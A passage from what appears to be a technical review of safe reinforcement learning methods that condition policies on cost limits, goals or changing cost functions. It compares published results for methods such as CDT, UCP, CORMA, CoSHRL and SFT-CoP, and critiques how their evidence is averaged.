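CCPO's average reward at the new limits was within 2% of its average over all thirteen limits. It earned about a tenth less reward than the simpler approach on two tasks and more on the other three.

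Yao and colleagues also tried blending the actions of two policies trained at the nearest limits. Blending worked poorly on Drone-Run, with an average excess of 60, but was almost perfectly safe on Ant-Run, with 8% less reward than CCPO. When the policies were trained at six limits instead of three, the average excess across four tasks was still 12.5, compared with 0.7 for CCPO.

Six of the ten new limits lie between limits used in training. Of the other four, only 10 and 15 are stricter than the training limits, which is the dangerous direction for extrapolation, and the results are averaged over all ten. On Ant-Run, an average excess of 3.25 could come from an excess of about 16 at each of these two limits and none at the others. The researchers report that performance changes smoothly with the limit, which makes such a jump unlikely, but the evidence is much better for interpolation than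 for limits stricter than those used in training.

### Asking for a reward and a cost

Unlike CCPO, which collects its own data, the model in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) learns only from recorded trips. The model, CDT, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It predicts the next action from the recent states and actions and from two requested numbers, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. If the operator requests a reward of 80 at a cost of 10 and the first step earns 2 and costs 1, the request becomes 78 and 9.

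Training uses a form of hindsight relabelling, which treats each recorded trip as though the operator had requested exactly the reward and cost that it produced. The model learns to imitate the trip's actions, without a multiplier or a cost critic. It is therefore trained only on limits that match costs in the data. In these experiments, the data covered a wide range of costs because they came from an agent that had trained under a gradually rising limit.

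An operator can easily request a reward that is impossible to earn within the cost limit. Suppose the best recorded trip with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 60 and cost 8. If the operator requests a reward of 80 with a cost limit of 10, the model might earn the reward but exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore generate impossible requests for training and pair each with the best recorded trip that respects its limit. Here, they would add a second copy of the trip that earned 60, labelled with a reward of 80 and a cost limit of 10, which teaches the model to fall short on reward rather than exceed the limit.

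On five Run and Circle tasks with a limit of 10, CDT's average cost was 0.72 times the limit, and it stayed within the limit on every task. Without the extra copies, its average cost was 1.54 times the limit. A standard decision transformer with only a cost request added averaged 4.42 times the limit. CDT earned slightly less reward than the standard transformer, scoring 83 against 86 on a scale of about 0 to 100.

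When Liu and colleagues varied the requested cost within the range of the data, the actual cost followed the request and stayed below it. When they requested costs above the highest recorded cost, the actual cost levelled off. At these higher requests, a simpler imitation method became much less safe in one task and lost reward in the others. Extrapolating upward carries little risk, so this test shows that the model behaves sensibly at unfamiliar requests, but not that it can be safer than its data.

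### Requests that the data do not support

By 2026, CDT had become a standard baseline. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitation trains the model to match both requested numbers, whereas a cost limit is only a ceiling. They also analyse when a request can be met. For an idealised CDT with unlimited data, they bound the gap between the request and the result by

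C · ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where H is the number of steps, ε is the chance that a step has an unusual outcome, C is a constant, and α is the smallest share of trips, from any start, that have exactly the requested reward and cost. (As printed, the bound for cost covers only how far the result falls below the request, which is the harmless direction, though the reasoning seems to work both ways.)

With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 40C if half the trips match the request and 1,020C if 1% do. If each step costs at most 1, a 100-step trip can't cost more than 100, so the bound guarantees little in absolute terms. But it does show which requests are risky, namely those for a high reward and a low cost that few recorded trips achieved together.

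Their method, RCDT, keeps CDT's two requests but changes the training to give more weight to recorded trips with high reward and low cost, favour actions that a reward critic rates highly, and penalise actions that a cost critic predicts will be high-cost. The weight λ on this penalty follows the usual multiplier update, with a fixed reference level in place of the limit. Each dataset has one reference level and one λ, whatever limit the operator later requests. RCDT therefore applies the same penalty at a limit of 80 as at a limit of 20, and relies on the requested numbers to change the behaviour.

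The tests used one policy for each of 34 datasets and three cost limits per policy. The table gives reward on a scale where 1 is the reward of the best recorded trip, and cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Benchmark | Datasets | Limits | CDT reward | CDT cost | RCDT reward | RCDT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 17 | 20, 40, 80 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 10, 20, 40 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
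| MetaDrive (driving) | 9 | 10, 20, 40 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

RCDT's average cost exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 datasets, compared with 11 for CDT. The two worst were tasks in which a car follows a circle, where the average cost was more than twice the limit.

These figures average over the three limits, so they are weak evidence that the policy responds to the requested limit. A policy that ignored the limit and always incurred a cost of 17 would have cost-to-limit ratios of 1.7, 0.85 and 0.43 for limits of 10, 20 and 40. These average 0.99, which counts as safe. The averages also don't separate requests that resemble the recorded trips from requests that don't.

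Bai and colleagues also tested how much the data matters by removing the 40% of trips with the highest rewards from five datasets and training again. RCDT stayed within the limit on all five, but its reward on a hopping task fell from 0.80 to 0.46. CDT exceeded the limit on one dataset, where its cost was 1.64 times the limit and RCDT's was 0.75 times.

### Practising a whole range of limits

An agent that can collect its own experience can train on more than three limits, including ones that a fixed dataset doesn't cover. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, draw a new budget between 0 and 30 for every training episode. Their policy, UCP, receives a running tally that starts at minus the budget and rises with each cost, so a tally of −5 means that 5 units are left. They found that a discounted tally performed much worse. They attribute this partly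 to dividing by γ at every step, which inflates early costs and gives the agent a wider range of values to handle. The multiplier also depends on the budget.

UCP also changes the constraint. Instead of limiting the expected cost, it requires the expected excess over the budget b to be zero, apart from a small tolerance:

E[ max(0, C − b) ] ≤ 0

where C is the total cost of an episode. Cheap trips can no longer pay for expensive ones. Under an expected-cost limit of 2, the warehouse robot could take a route with a cost of 5 on 40% of its trips and avoid all cost on the rest. Its expected excess would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the new constraint forbids this.

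Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested single policies at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, all within the range used in training. The table shows results for a budget of 25 in a Safety-Gymnasium task where a car drives to a series of targets.

| Constraint on | Budgets in training | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess (UCP) | 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |
| Excess | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
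| Expected cost | 0 to 30 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Expected cost | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |

With the standard constraint, training for all budgets at once lowered the return by about 8% and raised the cost slightly. With the constraint on excess, the same training raised the return but made overruns more common. The policy in the third row met the limit of 25 on average, with a cost of 24.4, but more than a third of its episodes exceeded the limit, and those had an average cost of 46.

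### Splitting one cost into several

The cost in these benchmarks is often a total of several kinds of harm. In a harder version of the car task, it combines driving through hazards, touching vases and setting vases in motion. Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave each kind its own budget, tally, cost critic and multiplier, and trained one policy to accept any combination of the three budgets. The table lists five combinations. (The three costs add up to slightly more than the benchmark's total, perhaps because it counts some steps with two violations only once.)

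| Budgets: hazards, vase contact, vase motion | Return | Total cost | Hazards | Vase contact | Vase motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 25, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 25, 0, 25 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same total cost, but it comes mostly from hazards in one and from moving vases in the other. The return is almost three times as high when the car may move vases. A single limit of 8 on the total cost would accept both policies, so a designer could not use it to express a greater concern for hazards than for vases, or the reverse.

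The total also didn't show how the limits interact. Relaxing the hazard budget alone adds 2.7 to the return, and relaxing the vase-motion budget alone adds 6.9. Relaxing both adds 13.6, more than the 9.6 from summing the separate gains, plausibly because a car that is allowed to cross hazards still has vases in its way.

In this task, the policy with a separate budget of 15 for each kind of harm earned more reward than the version with one summed cost (14.2 versus 12.5) at a lower total cost (12.5 versus 17.2). When the budgets were zero, as in the first row, the policy exceeded all three and accomplished nothing.

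In *CORMA*, Ni, You and colleagues (2026) studied separate cost limits using recorded data. Their tasks have up to three costs: one for collisions or leaving the permitted area, one for moving too fast and one for moving too slowly. The limits can conflict, because a drone that slows down to avoid collisions uses up its low-speed budget. The researchers judged a policy by the largest ratio of any cost to its limit, so meeting one limit doesn't make up for exceeding another.

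Requesting an achievable reward is harder with several limits, because each limit may rule out different rewards. With CORMA, the operator supplies only the limits, and the method chooses which reward to request. For each limit, a separate network estimates the achievable rewards as a normal distribution. A router network weights each estimate according to the current state, and the method multiplies the weighted distributions together. For example, if the collision network predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 5 and the high-speed network predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 10, equal weights give a combined estimate of 64. The more confident estimate counts for more, but 64 may still be higher than the collision limit allows.

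The compromise worked well on ten tasks, where CORMA's worst ratio was between 0.89 and 0.98. A version of CDT with several cost requests exceeded at least one limit on nine of the tasks and earned less reward than CORMA on eight. When a single network estimated the achievable reward from all the limits at once, the policy exceeded a limit on every task.

Summing the costs could have hidden some of these failures. On the task of driving a point robot to a goal, the extended CDT earned the highest reward of any method, but one of its costs was 1.47 times its limit. If the three limits were equal and the other two costs were half their limits, the total would be 18% below the combined limit.

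Ni and colleagues then tested slight, moderate and severe departures from the combinations of limits covered in training, on a task where a drone flies in a circle. CORMA kept each cost within its limit in all three groups, while the other methods' violations grew with distance from the training region. This is the most direct evidence of extrapolation in these experiments. But the distance measure doesn't distinguish tighter limits from looser ones. Halving one of three limits and raising it by half both count as a distance of 0.29, although only the tighter limit puts safety at risk.

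### Giving the policy a limit for each goal

In all these experiments, the policy is given its limit. The results show that one policy can keep roughly to a limit of 15 or 25 on request. Choosing which limit bay 7 should have requires a separate rule, such as a margin above the lowest achievable cost. Most of the tests also keep the task fixed. The car's targets move around, but one limit covers every target in an episode, so the policy never had to apply different limits to different goals.

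To use d(g), the policy would take the form π(a | s, g, b), where b is the budget left for the current goal. When the operator names a goal, the system sets b to d(g) and then subtracts each cost from it. The system should discard any unused budget on arrival. Otherwise, budget left over from trips to the near goal would allow extra risk on the way to the far one, which is the same flaw the pooled limit has.

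The multiplier would have to depend on both the goal and the cost limit. In the earlier two-goal example, the shortcut costs 4 and the detour 0 for the near goal, while the shortcut costs 18 and the detour 12 for the far goal. The table shows the multiplier that each limit on expected cost requires.

| Limit | Near goal | Far goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Infeasible |
| 13 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

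At a limit of 13, the near goal needs no penalty and the far goal needs a penalty of 2 per unit of cost. A multiplier that depends only on the budget, like UCP's, can't provide both. RCDT uses a single multiplier, which is even less flexible, though its requested cost might partly compensate.

Training also needs suitable pairs of goals and limits. If the algorithm draws them independently, it will often pair the far goal with an infeasible limit, below 12, and that pair's multiplier will grow without bound. If it always uses the current d(g), the policy never trains on the same goal with two different limits, so it may perform badly when the designer later revises them. It would be better to vary each goal's limit between the costs of its safest and fastest routes, which means 0 to 4 for the near goal and 12 to 18 for the far one. The algorithm would have to estimate these ranges for goals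 it hasn't encountered.

Hindsight relabelling still works but has to change the budget along with the goal. Suppose the robot sets out for the far goal with a budget of 13, incurs a cost of 3 and ends up at the near goal, whose limit is 1. In the relabelled copy, the budget starts at 1 and ends at −2, so the trip becomes an example of exceeding the limit. The recorded costs are enough for this calculation as long as the cost function doesn't depend on the goal.

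Methods that learn from recorded trips face a shortage of data. Bai and colleagues note that their analysis extends to requests with more parts, and a goal would be one more part. If 10% of the trips match the requested reward and cost, and those trips are spread evenly over 50 goals, only 0.2% of all trips also match the requested goal.

Separate limits could also represent the household robot's room permissions, with one limit per room that changes with the task. Ten rooms, each open or closed, give 1,024 combinations, which is far more variety than three budgets for one drone.

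A convincing test would hold out some goals, some cost limits, and some pairings of goals and limits that appear separately in training. It would also include limits stricter than any used in training, and it would report the largest amount by which the cost exceeded the limit for each goal instead of an average.

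## Experiments that change the goal and keep the cost function

Several research groups have tested agents that receive a different goal on each trip while the definition of danger, such as being close to an obstacle, stays the same. Because the cost depends on the route to the goal, most of their methods use a goal-conditioned cost critic, Q_C(s, a, g), but they compare its predictions with different limits. Some apply a cutoff to each stretch of a route, some set a limit for a whole trip or team, and some check a threshold at every step.

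### A safety prediction without the goal

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows what a safety prediction loses when it leaves out the goal. The method uses no cost function or limit, and its only safety signal is one bit that records whether an episode ended in a failure, such as a fall. A network Z(s, a) learns to predict the probability that the agent will still be going at a random future step, which is h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1). If the agent will last exactly L more steps, the correct value of Z is 1 − γ^L. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.63 for 100 steps and 0.10 for 10 steps. The algorithm adds log Z to each action's score for reaching the goal, so an action that leaves the agent 10 steps gets about 1.9 less from this term than one that leaves it 100.

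In twelve simulated tasks where robots could fall or enter hazards, robots trained with the method spent at least as much time at the goal as those trained with the method it extends, and clearly more in nine tasks. But Z averages over all the goals the agent pursued in training, so it can be too high for a goal beyond a pit and too low for a goal away from the pit.

The safety critics of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also don't take the goal as an input, but they predict what a separate safety policy with no goal would do, whereas Z predicts the results of goal-seeking behaviour. Leaving the goal out of Z matters little if most failures are falls that could happen on the way to any goal, and more if the danger lies on the route to a particular one. Li and colleagues average their results over 128 parallel test environments, so the figures don't show whether survival was worse for some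 goals.

### A graph of visited states

Feng and colleagues, who claim that a CMDP's cost limit does not carry over to many goals, use the goal-conditioned cost critic to plan routes. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a goal-conditioned policy without any constraint, along with one critic that predicts the number of steps to a goal and another that predicts the cost.
2. Fine-tune the policy with a Lagrange multiplier and a limit of 10, which gives a second, constrained policy.
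3. Build a graph whose nodes are states the robot visited in training. For each pair of states, use the critics to predict the distance and cost of going from one to the other.
4. Delete every edge whose predicted distance exceeds a cutoff d_max or whose predicted cost exceeds a cutoff c_max.
5. Search the remaining graph for a short route and send the constrained policy to one waypoint after another.

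The limit is used only in step 2, as a tuning parameter. Feng and colleagues warn that setting it too low makes the policy concentrate on avoiding cost instead of reaching goals. The search in step 5 uses c_max instead of the limit.

The cost critic is distributional, meaning it predicts a probability for each of a range of possible costs. The researchers chose this design because it makes the predictions more accurate, but the search uses only the average, so it can't distinguish a small certain cost from a rare large one with the same average.

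The algorithm trains the critics on varied trips by sampling random pairs of states and practising on the pairs whose predicted distance or cost is closest to a chosen target. The waypoints keep each stretch short because goal-conditioned policies become less reliable over long distances.

The cutoff c_max limits the cost of each edge, not the total cost of a trip. With a cutoff of 1, the search allows a route of three edges that cost 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7, but rejects a safer route with one edge that costs 1.2 and two that cost nothing. A distant goal needs more edges, and each may cost up to c_max, so the total cost allowed grows with distance. The edge costs are also predictions for the unconstrained policy, although the constrained policy makes the trip. If the constrained policy is more careful, the predictions are too high, which is safer than if they were too low.

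### Reading the results against the limit of 10

Feng and colleagues ran experiments on a simple 2D map and in four simulated interiors where the robot navigates by camera. The table gives the average cost for a single robot in the 2D map and in one of the interiors, SC2 Staging 08.

| Problems | Unconstrained policy | Constrained policy | Constrained policy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, easy | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
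| 2D, medium | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| 2D, hard | 3.98 | 4.19 | 3.09 |
| Camera, easy | 3.16 | 1.85 | 1.28 |
| Camera, medium | 4.98 | 4.77 | 3.35 |
| Camera, hard | 13.41 | 10.43 | 9.62 |

In the 2D map, the unconstrained policy's average cost is already less than half the limit, so the multiplier probably stayed near zero. That would explain why the two policies behave almost identically. The difference between their average costs (4.19 and 3.98) is within the noise, because costs vary so much between problems that each average has a standard error of about 0.6.

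In the other three interiors, the constraint lowered the average cost of the hard camera problems from 13.8–16.4 to 8.6–11.6. It lowered the average for the medium problems by only 4% to 14%. A shared multiplier reduces cost where that takes the fewest extra steps. Here that seems to have been on the risky trips, whereas in the two-goal example it was on the safer ones.

The mix of practice goals probably mattered too. An equal mix of easy, medium and hard goals would have had an average cost of about 7 without any constraint, so a pooled limit of 10 would have changed nothing. The limit could affect the policy only if training favoured higher-cost trips or if the policy was still incurring higher costs at that stage.

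The constrained policy's average cost of 10.43 may exceed the limit of 10, but the limit applies to discounted cost, and the results list "cumulative cost" without specifying whether it is discounted. If it isn't, the policy may have met the limit. For example, a cost of 10.43 spread evenly over 20 steps gives a discounted cost of about 9.5 with γ = 0.99. If the reported cost is discounted, the policy slightly exceeded the limit. The search's average of 9.62 is below the limit either way, because discounting can only reduce a cost.

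An average below 10 can still include large violations. On the easy camera problems, the unconstrained policy averaged 3.16 with a standard deviation of 9.40. One trip with a cost of nearly 70 and 49 ordinary trips would produce that spread. Feng and colleagues report averages over 50 random problems at each level of difficulty, but not how many trips exceeded 10, so the results can't show whether any policy met the same limit for every goal.

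Search became more useful when several robots shared the map. The planner uses conflict-based search, which plans a route for each robot separately. When two routes collide, it forbids one robot or the other from being there at that moment and plans again. With ten robots on the hard problems in SC2 Staging 08, the method had a cost of 13.87 and succeeded in 92% of runs. Without safety pruning, it had a cost of 27.37 and succeeded in 62%. It isn't clear whether these costs are totals, averages or the cost of the worst robot. The last seems most likely, since the cost on the easy 2D problems rises from 0.49 for one robot to 1.68 for five and 2.72 for twenty.

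The test problems used new combinations of start and goal, but in maps where the robot had trained and with waypoints it had already visited. The results are evidence that the critics generalise to new pairs of familiar places, but provide little evidence of how they would perform in unfamiliar buildings.

### One bound for a whole team

Pruning can make a goal unreachable. If every way into a room has a high predicted cost, the planner deletes them all, even if the risk could be acceptable for the mission as a whole. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) therefore keeps the high-cost edges and limits the total predicted cost instead. The user chooses one bound Δ for the team, and the planner looks for the shortest set of collision-free routes whose predicted costs add up to at most Δ.

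The planner gives each robot its own budget, starting with an equal share of Δ. It then finds the robot's shortest route within that budget by tracking the cost of each partial route and abandoning any that goes over. If a robot has no route within its budget, the planner moves some of the team's allowance to it, using one of two rules:

- EQUIRIS raises the budget of each stuck robot to the cost of its safest route and takes the difference from robots that have more than they need.
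- WALRIS sets a price p on cost. Each robot chooses the route with the lowest value of steps + p × cost, and the planner raises the price if the total cost is above Δ and lowers it otherwise.

In the earlier two-goal example, a robot can reach the near goal in 5 steps at a cost of 4 or in 9 steps at no cost. It can reach the far goal in 20 steps at a cost of 18 or in 32 steps at a cost of 12. Suppose one robot heads for each goal and Δ is 18.

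| Rule | Near robot | Far robot | Total cost | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Budget 9, shortcut | Budget 9, no route | None | None |
| EQUIRIS | Budget 6, shortcut | Budget 12, detour | 16 | 37 |
| WALRIS | Detour, cost 0 | Shortcut, cost 18 | 18 | 29 |

EQUIRIS moves 3 units from the near robot to the far one and stops, because both now have a route. WALRIS finds that at any price between 1 and 2 the near robot prefers its detour and the far robot its shortcut, which saves another 8 steps. (This is an idealised version. The real algorithm tries only budgets slightly above or below each robot's current one, so it could miss a jump from 12 to 18, although a large graph usually offers routes in between.)

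The price has the same effect as the shared multiplier of a pooled limit. The near robot gives up its shortcut so that the far robot can incur a cost of 18. Parimi and Williams suggest that a user who finds the plan too risky for one robot can lower Δ to get a more balanced one. In this example, lowering Δ from 22 to 18 makes the plan less balanced, because the near robot's cost falls from 4 to 0 while the far robot's stays at 18.

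A team bound avoids one weakness of a pooled limit because it applies to the goals of the current mission, so it doesn't depend on how often each goal came up in training. However, the risk that one robot is allowed to take still depends on where the others are going.

The experiments covered 1,500 problems with five or ten robots, in the same 2D map and in four camera environments. For each problem, the researchers calculated the total cost of the safest plan and of the shortest plan, then set Δ at five levels between the two. In the example, the range would be 12 to 22 and the middle level would be 17. The bound therefore depends on the goals, much like a margin above the lowest achievable cost, although a user could also choose a single Δ for every mission.

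At the strictest level, EQUIRIS succeeded on 74% of the 2D problems and 76% of the camera problems, and WALRIS did better. Both succeeded on almost all the problems once the bound was slightly looser. WALRIS found shorter routes than EQUIRIS at the middle and upper levels.

When the researchers gave each of ten robots a fixed, equal share of the total budget, no run on the hard problems succeeded at any budget level. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a uniform per-goal limit. Even at the loosest level, where the total was enough for every robot to take its shortest route, at least one robot in every team needed more than a tenth of it. But a mission fails if a single robot fails, so we can't tell from this result how many individual goals the equal share ruled out.

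Both the planner and the reported totals use the critic's predicted costs. Parimi and Williams acknowledge that the bound therefore limits a proxy for real danger, and that errors in the critic distort that proxy. They report costs for the team, not for each robot or goal. As in Feng and colleagues' work, the tests used new starts and goals in familiar surroundings, and Parimi and Williams describe unseen layouts as an open challenge. They also used the planner to fly small drones without collisions, both in simulation and in a room with motion capture.

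### A separate budget for each trip

*Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2023) applies the limit to each trip. In its method, CoSHRL, a goal-conditioned agent learns to travel between nearby points as quickly as possible. The agent ignores cost when it chooses actions, but it learns to predict the cost of each short journey.

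When the operator names a distant goal, a search grows a tree of randomly chosen waypoints from the robot's position. It adds a branch only if the total cost of the path from the start to the end of that branch stays within a limit K. For example, if K is 8 and the path so far costs 7, the search rejects a branch that costs 2. The costs are undiscounted, so a hazard near the end of a long trip counts in full.

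This design avoids several problems with a trained-in limit. It uses no multiplier, so it has no shared penalty weight that trades safety on one goal against speed on another. The operator can change K without retraining, and could just as easily give each goal its own K. If the search finds no route within the limit, the robot can refuse the goal before it sets off, although a search that stops early may miss a route that exists.

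Lu and colleagues also apply the limit to conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst share α of trips. Suppose a route has two independent stretches, each of which costs 0 or 4 with equal probability. The total is 0, 4 or 8 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is 4, so a limit of 5 on average cost allows the route. The worst half of trips averages 6, so a limit of 5 on conditional value at risk with α = 0.5 forbids it. The search assumes that stretches are independent when it combines them. If the two stretches always have the same cost, for instance because the whole floor is either wet or dry, the worst half averages 8 and the search underestimates the risk.

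The first test used a simulated maze with two hazardous areas. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, the robot reached nearly every goal and exceeded the limit on 4%, 6% and 6% of trips. Two standard constrained algorithms almost never reached the goal in this maze. In a maze that the robot saw only through a camera, it exceeded limits of 0, 4 and 8 on 2%, 4% and 5% of trips. Two methods without a constraint had a cost above 8 on more than half of their trips in the camera maze.

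The researchers then randomized the cost of each step in a hazard and kept K at 10. SoRB, in the last row, plans a route on a similar graph but ignores cost.

| Limit of 10 applies to | Average cost | Average over that worst share | Trips above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% of trips | 7.90 | 8.47 | 16% |
| Worst 50% of trips | 6.68 | 9.20 | 11% |
| Worst 10% of trips | 6.47 | 12.11 | 7% |
| Nothing (SoRB) | 8.06 | None | 30.5% |

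The strictest version had the fewest trips with a cost above 10, but it violated its constraint because the costs of its worst tenth of trips averaged 12.11. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of costs the critic can represent.

These percentages are more useful than an average because each trip has a random start and goal and has to meet the limit by itself. However, they aren't broken down by goal. In the first maze, every goal was in the same room, and with about 100 trips per setting, six violations are too few to show whether they cluster around particular goals. The goals were new positions in a maze where the agent had already trained.

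### Switching to a recovery policy

CoSHRL adds up the cost of a trip before the robot leaves. Cao and colleagues make no such plan, and instead check a prediction at every step:

- If Q_C(s, a, g) ≤ 1.5, the goal-conditioned policy acts.
- If Q_C(s, a, g) > 1.5, the recovery policy acts.

The recovery policy also heads for the goal, but with a large penalty on predicted cost. It learns from expert trips that ran into the obstacle, because trips without a violation contain no examples of recovery. The researchers also remove the cost of the robot's last step in the unsafe region to encourage it to leave.

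The threshold and the critic don't fit together as printed. Cao and colleagues describe Q_C as the probability of a future violation and train it with the formula

Q_C(s, a, g) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q_C(s′, a′, g) ]

where c is 0 or 1. The result can never exceed 1, so a threshold of 1.5 would never activate the recovery policy. They also define Q_C as the expected discounted total of future costs, which can exceed 1.5. Since the method had much lower costs than the one it builds on, the software presumably used this total or a different threshold.

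Even with the total, a threshold of 1.5 doesn't keep the cost of a trip below 1.5, because the switch depends only on future cost. If the gripper has already been inside the obstacle's box for one step and the critic predicts a further cost of 1.4, the goal-conditioned policy stays in control, although the trip's expected total is 2.4. The arm may also clip the obstacle for one step on the way to a target on the open table without triggering a switch, even if going round it would be easy.

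The tests used the four obstacle tasks described earlier and varied the share of the recorded data that came from experts rather than random movement. Across all settings, the method succeeded in 73% of trips, with an average cost of 1.22. WGCSL, the imitation method its goal-conditioned policy is based on, succeeded in 55%, with a cost of 6.39. The two strongest competing methods succeeded in about 65%, with a cost of more than 4.

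The average cost of 1.22 is below the limit, but some of the results it includes are above it. In the lifting task, the cost rose from 0.87 with expert data alone to 2.52 when 90% of the data were random. The sliding task had a cost of 1.75 with the same mixture. The average therefore hides tasks that exceeded the limit, and each task's figure is itself an average over many target positions. The targets and obstacles were in new random positions within the range that the training data covered.

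For a trial on a real Panda arm, Cao and colleagues trained the method in a second simulator, where it succeeded in 96.7% of trips at a cost of 0.98. WGCSL, which has no safety mechanism, succeeded in 78.3% at a cost of 1.49, so it would also have met the limit if that was again 1.5. The real arm then pushed an object round an obstacle without further training. The researchers give an example but report no success rate or cost for the real arm, so the trial shows that the policy can run on hardware but not how safely.

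### Safe subgoals under one episode limit

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned policy to choose waypoints, where CoSHRL uses a search. In their method, ITES, a high-level policy picks a new subgoal every 10 or 20 steps and a low-level policy moves towards it. Three components encourage safety:

- A cost model predicts whether a proposed subgoal is in a safe place.
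- A high-level critic Q_C(s, subgoal, g) predicts the cost from now until the end of the episode, and a multiplier rises when the prediction exceeds the limit d.
- A learned model of the robot's movements lets the low-level policy practise in imagination and avoid actions that would lead into danger.

The cost model was not enough by itself, because a subgoal just behind an obstacle may be safe to occupy but not safe to reach. The high-level critic addresses this by predicting the cost of reaching the subgoal. Like the switch of Cao and colleagues, it counts only future cost, not cost the robot has already incurred. All goals and states share one multiplier, so the method doesn't enforce the limit for each goal separately.

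The critic predicts discounted costs, but the reported costs are undiscounted. The difference is modest because discounting applies once per subgoal. In a 500-step episode with 25 subgoals and γ = 0.99, a cost of 28 spread evenly over the episode comes to about 25 after discounting.

| Task | Limit | Success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 |
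| Four-legged robot, W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 |
| Arm pushing an object | 25 | 42% | 12.8 |

Single-policy methods mostly failed at these tasks, and some had low costs only because the robot stayed in place. In the C-shaped maze, ITES had a 42% lower cost than a version of the same hierarchy that relied on a multiplier alone, with a similar success rate. Removing the low-level safety component made costs more variable, because the robot could enter a dangerous area on the way to a safe subgoal.

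Gorbov and colleagues report that ITES consistently met the cost limit of 25 across its five training runs, but their figures for the C-shaped maze contradict this. The average cost there was 15.2, with a spread of 17.3. Five costs between 0 and 25 that average 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above about 14, so if 17.3 is the standard deviation across runs, at least one run exceeded the limit. If it is the standard deviation across episodes, some episodes exceeded the limit.

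The maze diagrams show one start and one final goal, so those results probably don't test new goals, although the critic takes the goal as an input. The researchers also tested ITES on Safety Gym's Goal task, which does vary the target. With a limit of 40 on the total cost of each episode, ITES averaged 32.8 with a point robot and 21.7 with a car.

The two mazes provide evidence about the cost limit. The robot is the same and the cost function has the same form, 1 for every step too close to a wall, but Gorbov and colleagues set the limit at 25 in the C-shaped maze and 200 in the W-shaped maze. All seven methods tested in the W-shaped maze had an average cost of at least 100, including those that never reached the goal, so none would have met a limit of 25 on average. A limit of 200 in the C-shaped maze would have constrained none of them on average.

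## Experiments that transfer policies between tasks with different costs

In the experiments so far, agents met new limits and new goals, but a hazard always had the same cost. The cost function can also change with the task. For the household robot, the task determines whether entering the bedroom breaks a rule. An agent that learned every task from scratch would break each new rule many times while learning. To avoid this, several methods reuse something from earlier tasks, such as old policies, a learned prediction of failure or recordings of trips.

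### Pricing an old policy on a new task

A robot can work out what an old policy would cost under a new rule without running it again, provided it has kept the right records. The usual tool is successor features. It assumes that the reward and cost of every task are weighted sums of the same known features of a step:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w_r and c(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w_c

Here φ is a list of numbers that describes the step, and w_r and w_c are lists of weights that belong to the task. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Because the weights stay the same throughout a trip, they can be moved outside the sum over time:

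Q_C(s, a) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φₜ · w_c ] = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ φₜ ] · w_c = ψ(s, a) · w_c

The policy's successor features, ψ(s, a), are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An algorithm learns ψ as it would learn a critic, with φ + γψ(s′, a′) as the target. The predicted discounted total reward is ψ(s, a) · w_r. A new task changes only the weights, so the policy's ψ remains valid as long as the physics stays the same.

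Suppose a robot sweeps a warehouse, and its two features count its steps in the loading bay and its steps on the walkway. The new task gives a reward of 2 for each step in the bay and 1 for each step on the walkway, so w_r = (2, 1). People use the walkway, so each step there has a cost of 1, and w_c = (0, 1). The robot has two old policies, and there is no discounting.

| Old policy | Bay steps | Walkway steps | Reward on the new task | Cost on the new task |
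|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

If forklifts made the bay dangerous instead, w_c would be (1, 0) and the costs would be 10 and 4.

### Choosing among old policies under a limit

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, use these predictions to build a policy for the new task. (This is a different group from Feng, Parimi and Williams.) In each state, their method, SFT-CoP, scores every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest score:

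max over a and i of [ ψᵢ(s, a) · w_r − λ ψᵢ(s, a) · w_c ]

The robot can therefore follow policy A in one part of the building and policy B in another, and may do better than either.

The new task needs its own multiplier λ, and learning it by trial and error would defeat the purpose of the transfer. SFT-CoP instead estimates it from the old policies' predicted rewards and costs, by repeating two steps:

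1. Find the old policy with the highest reward minus λ times its cost.
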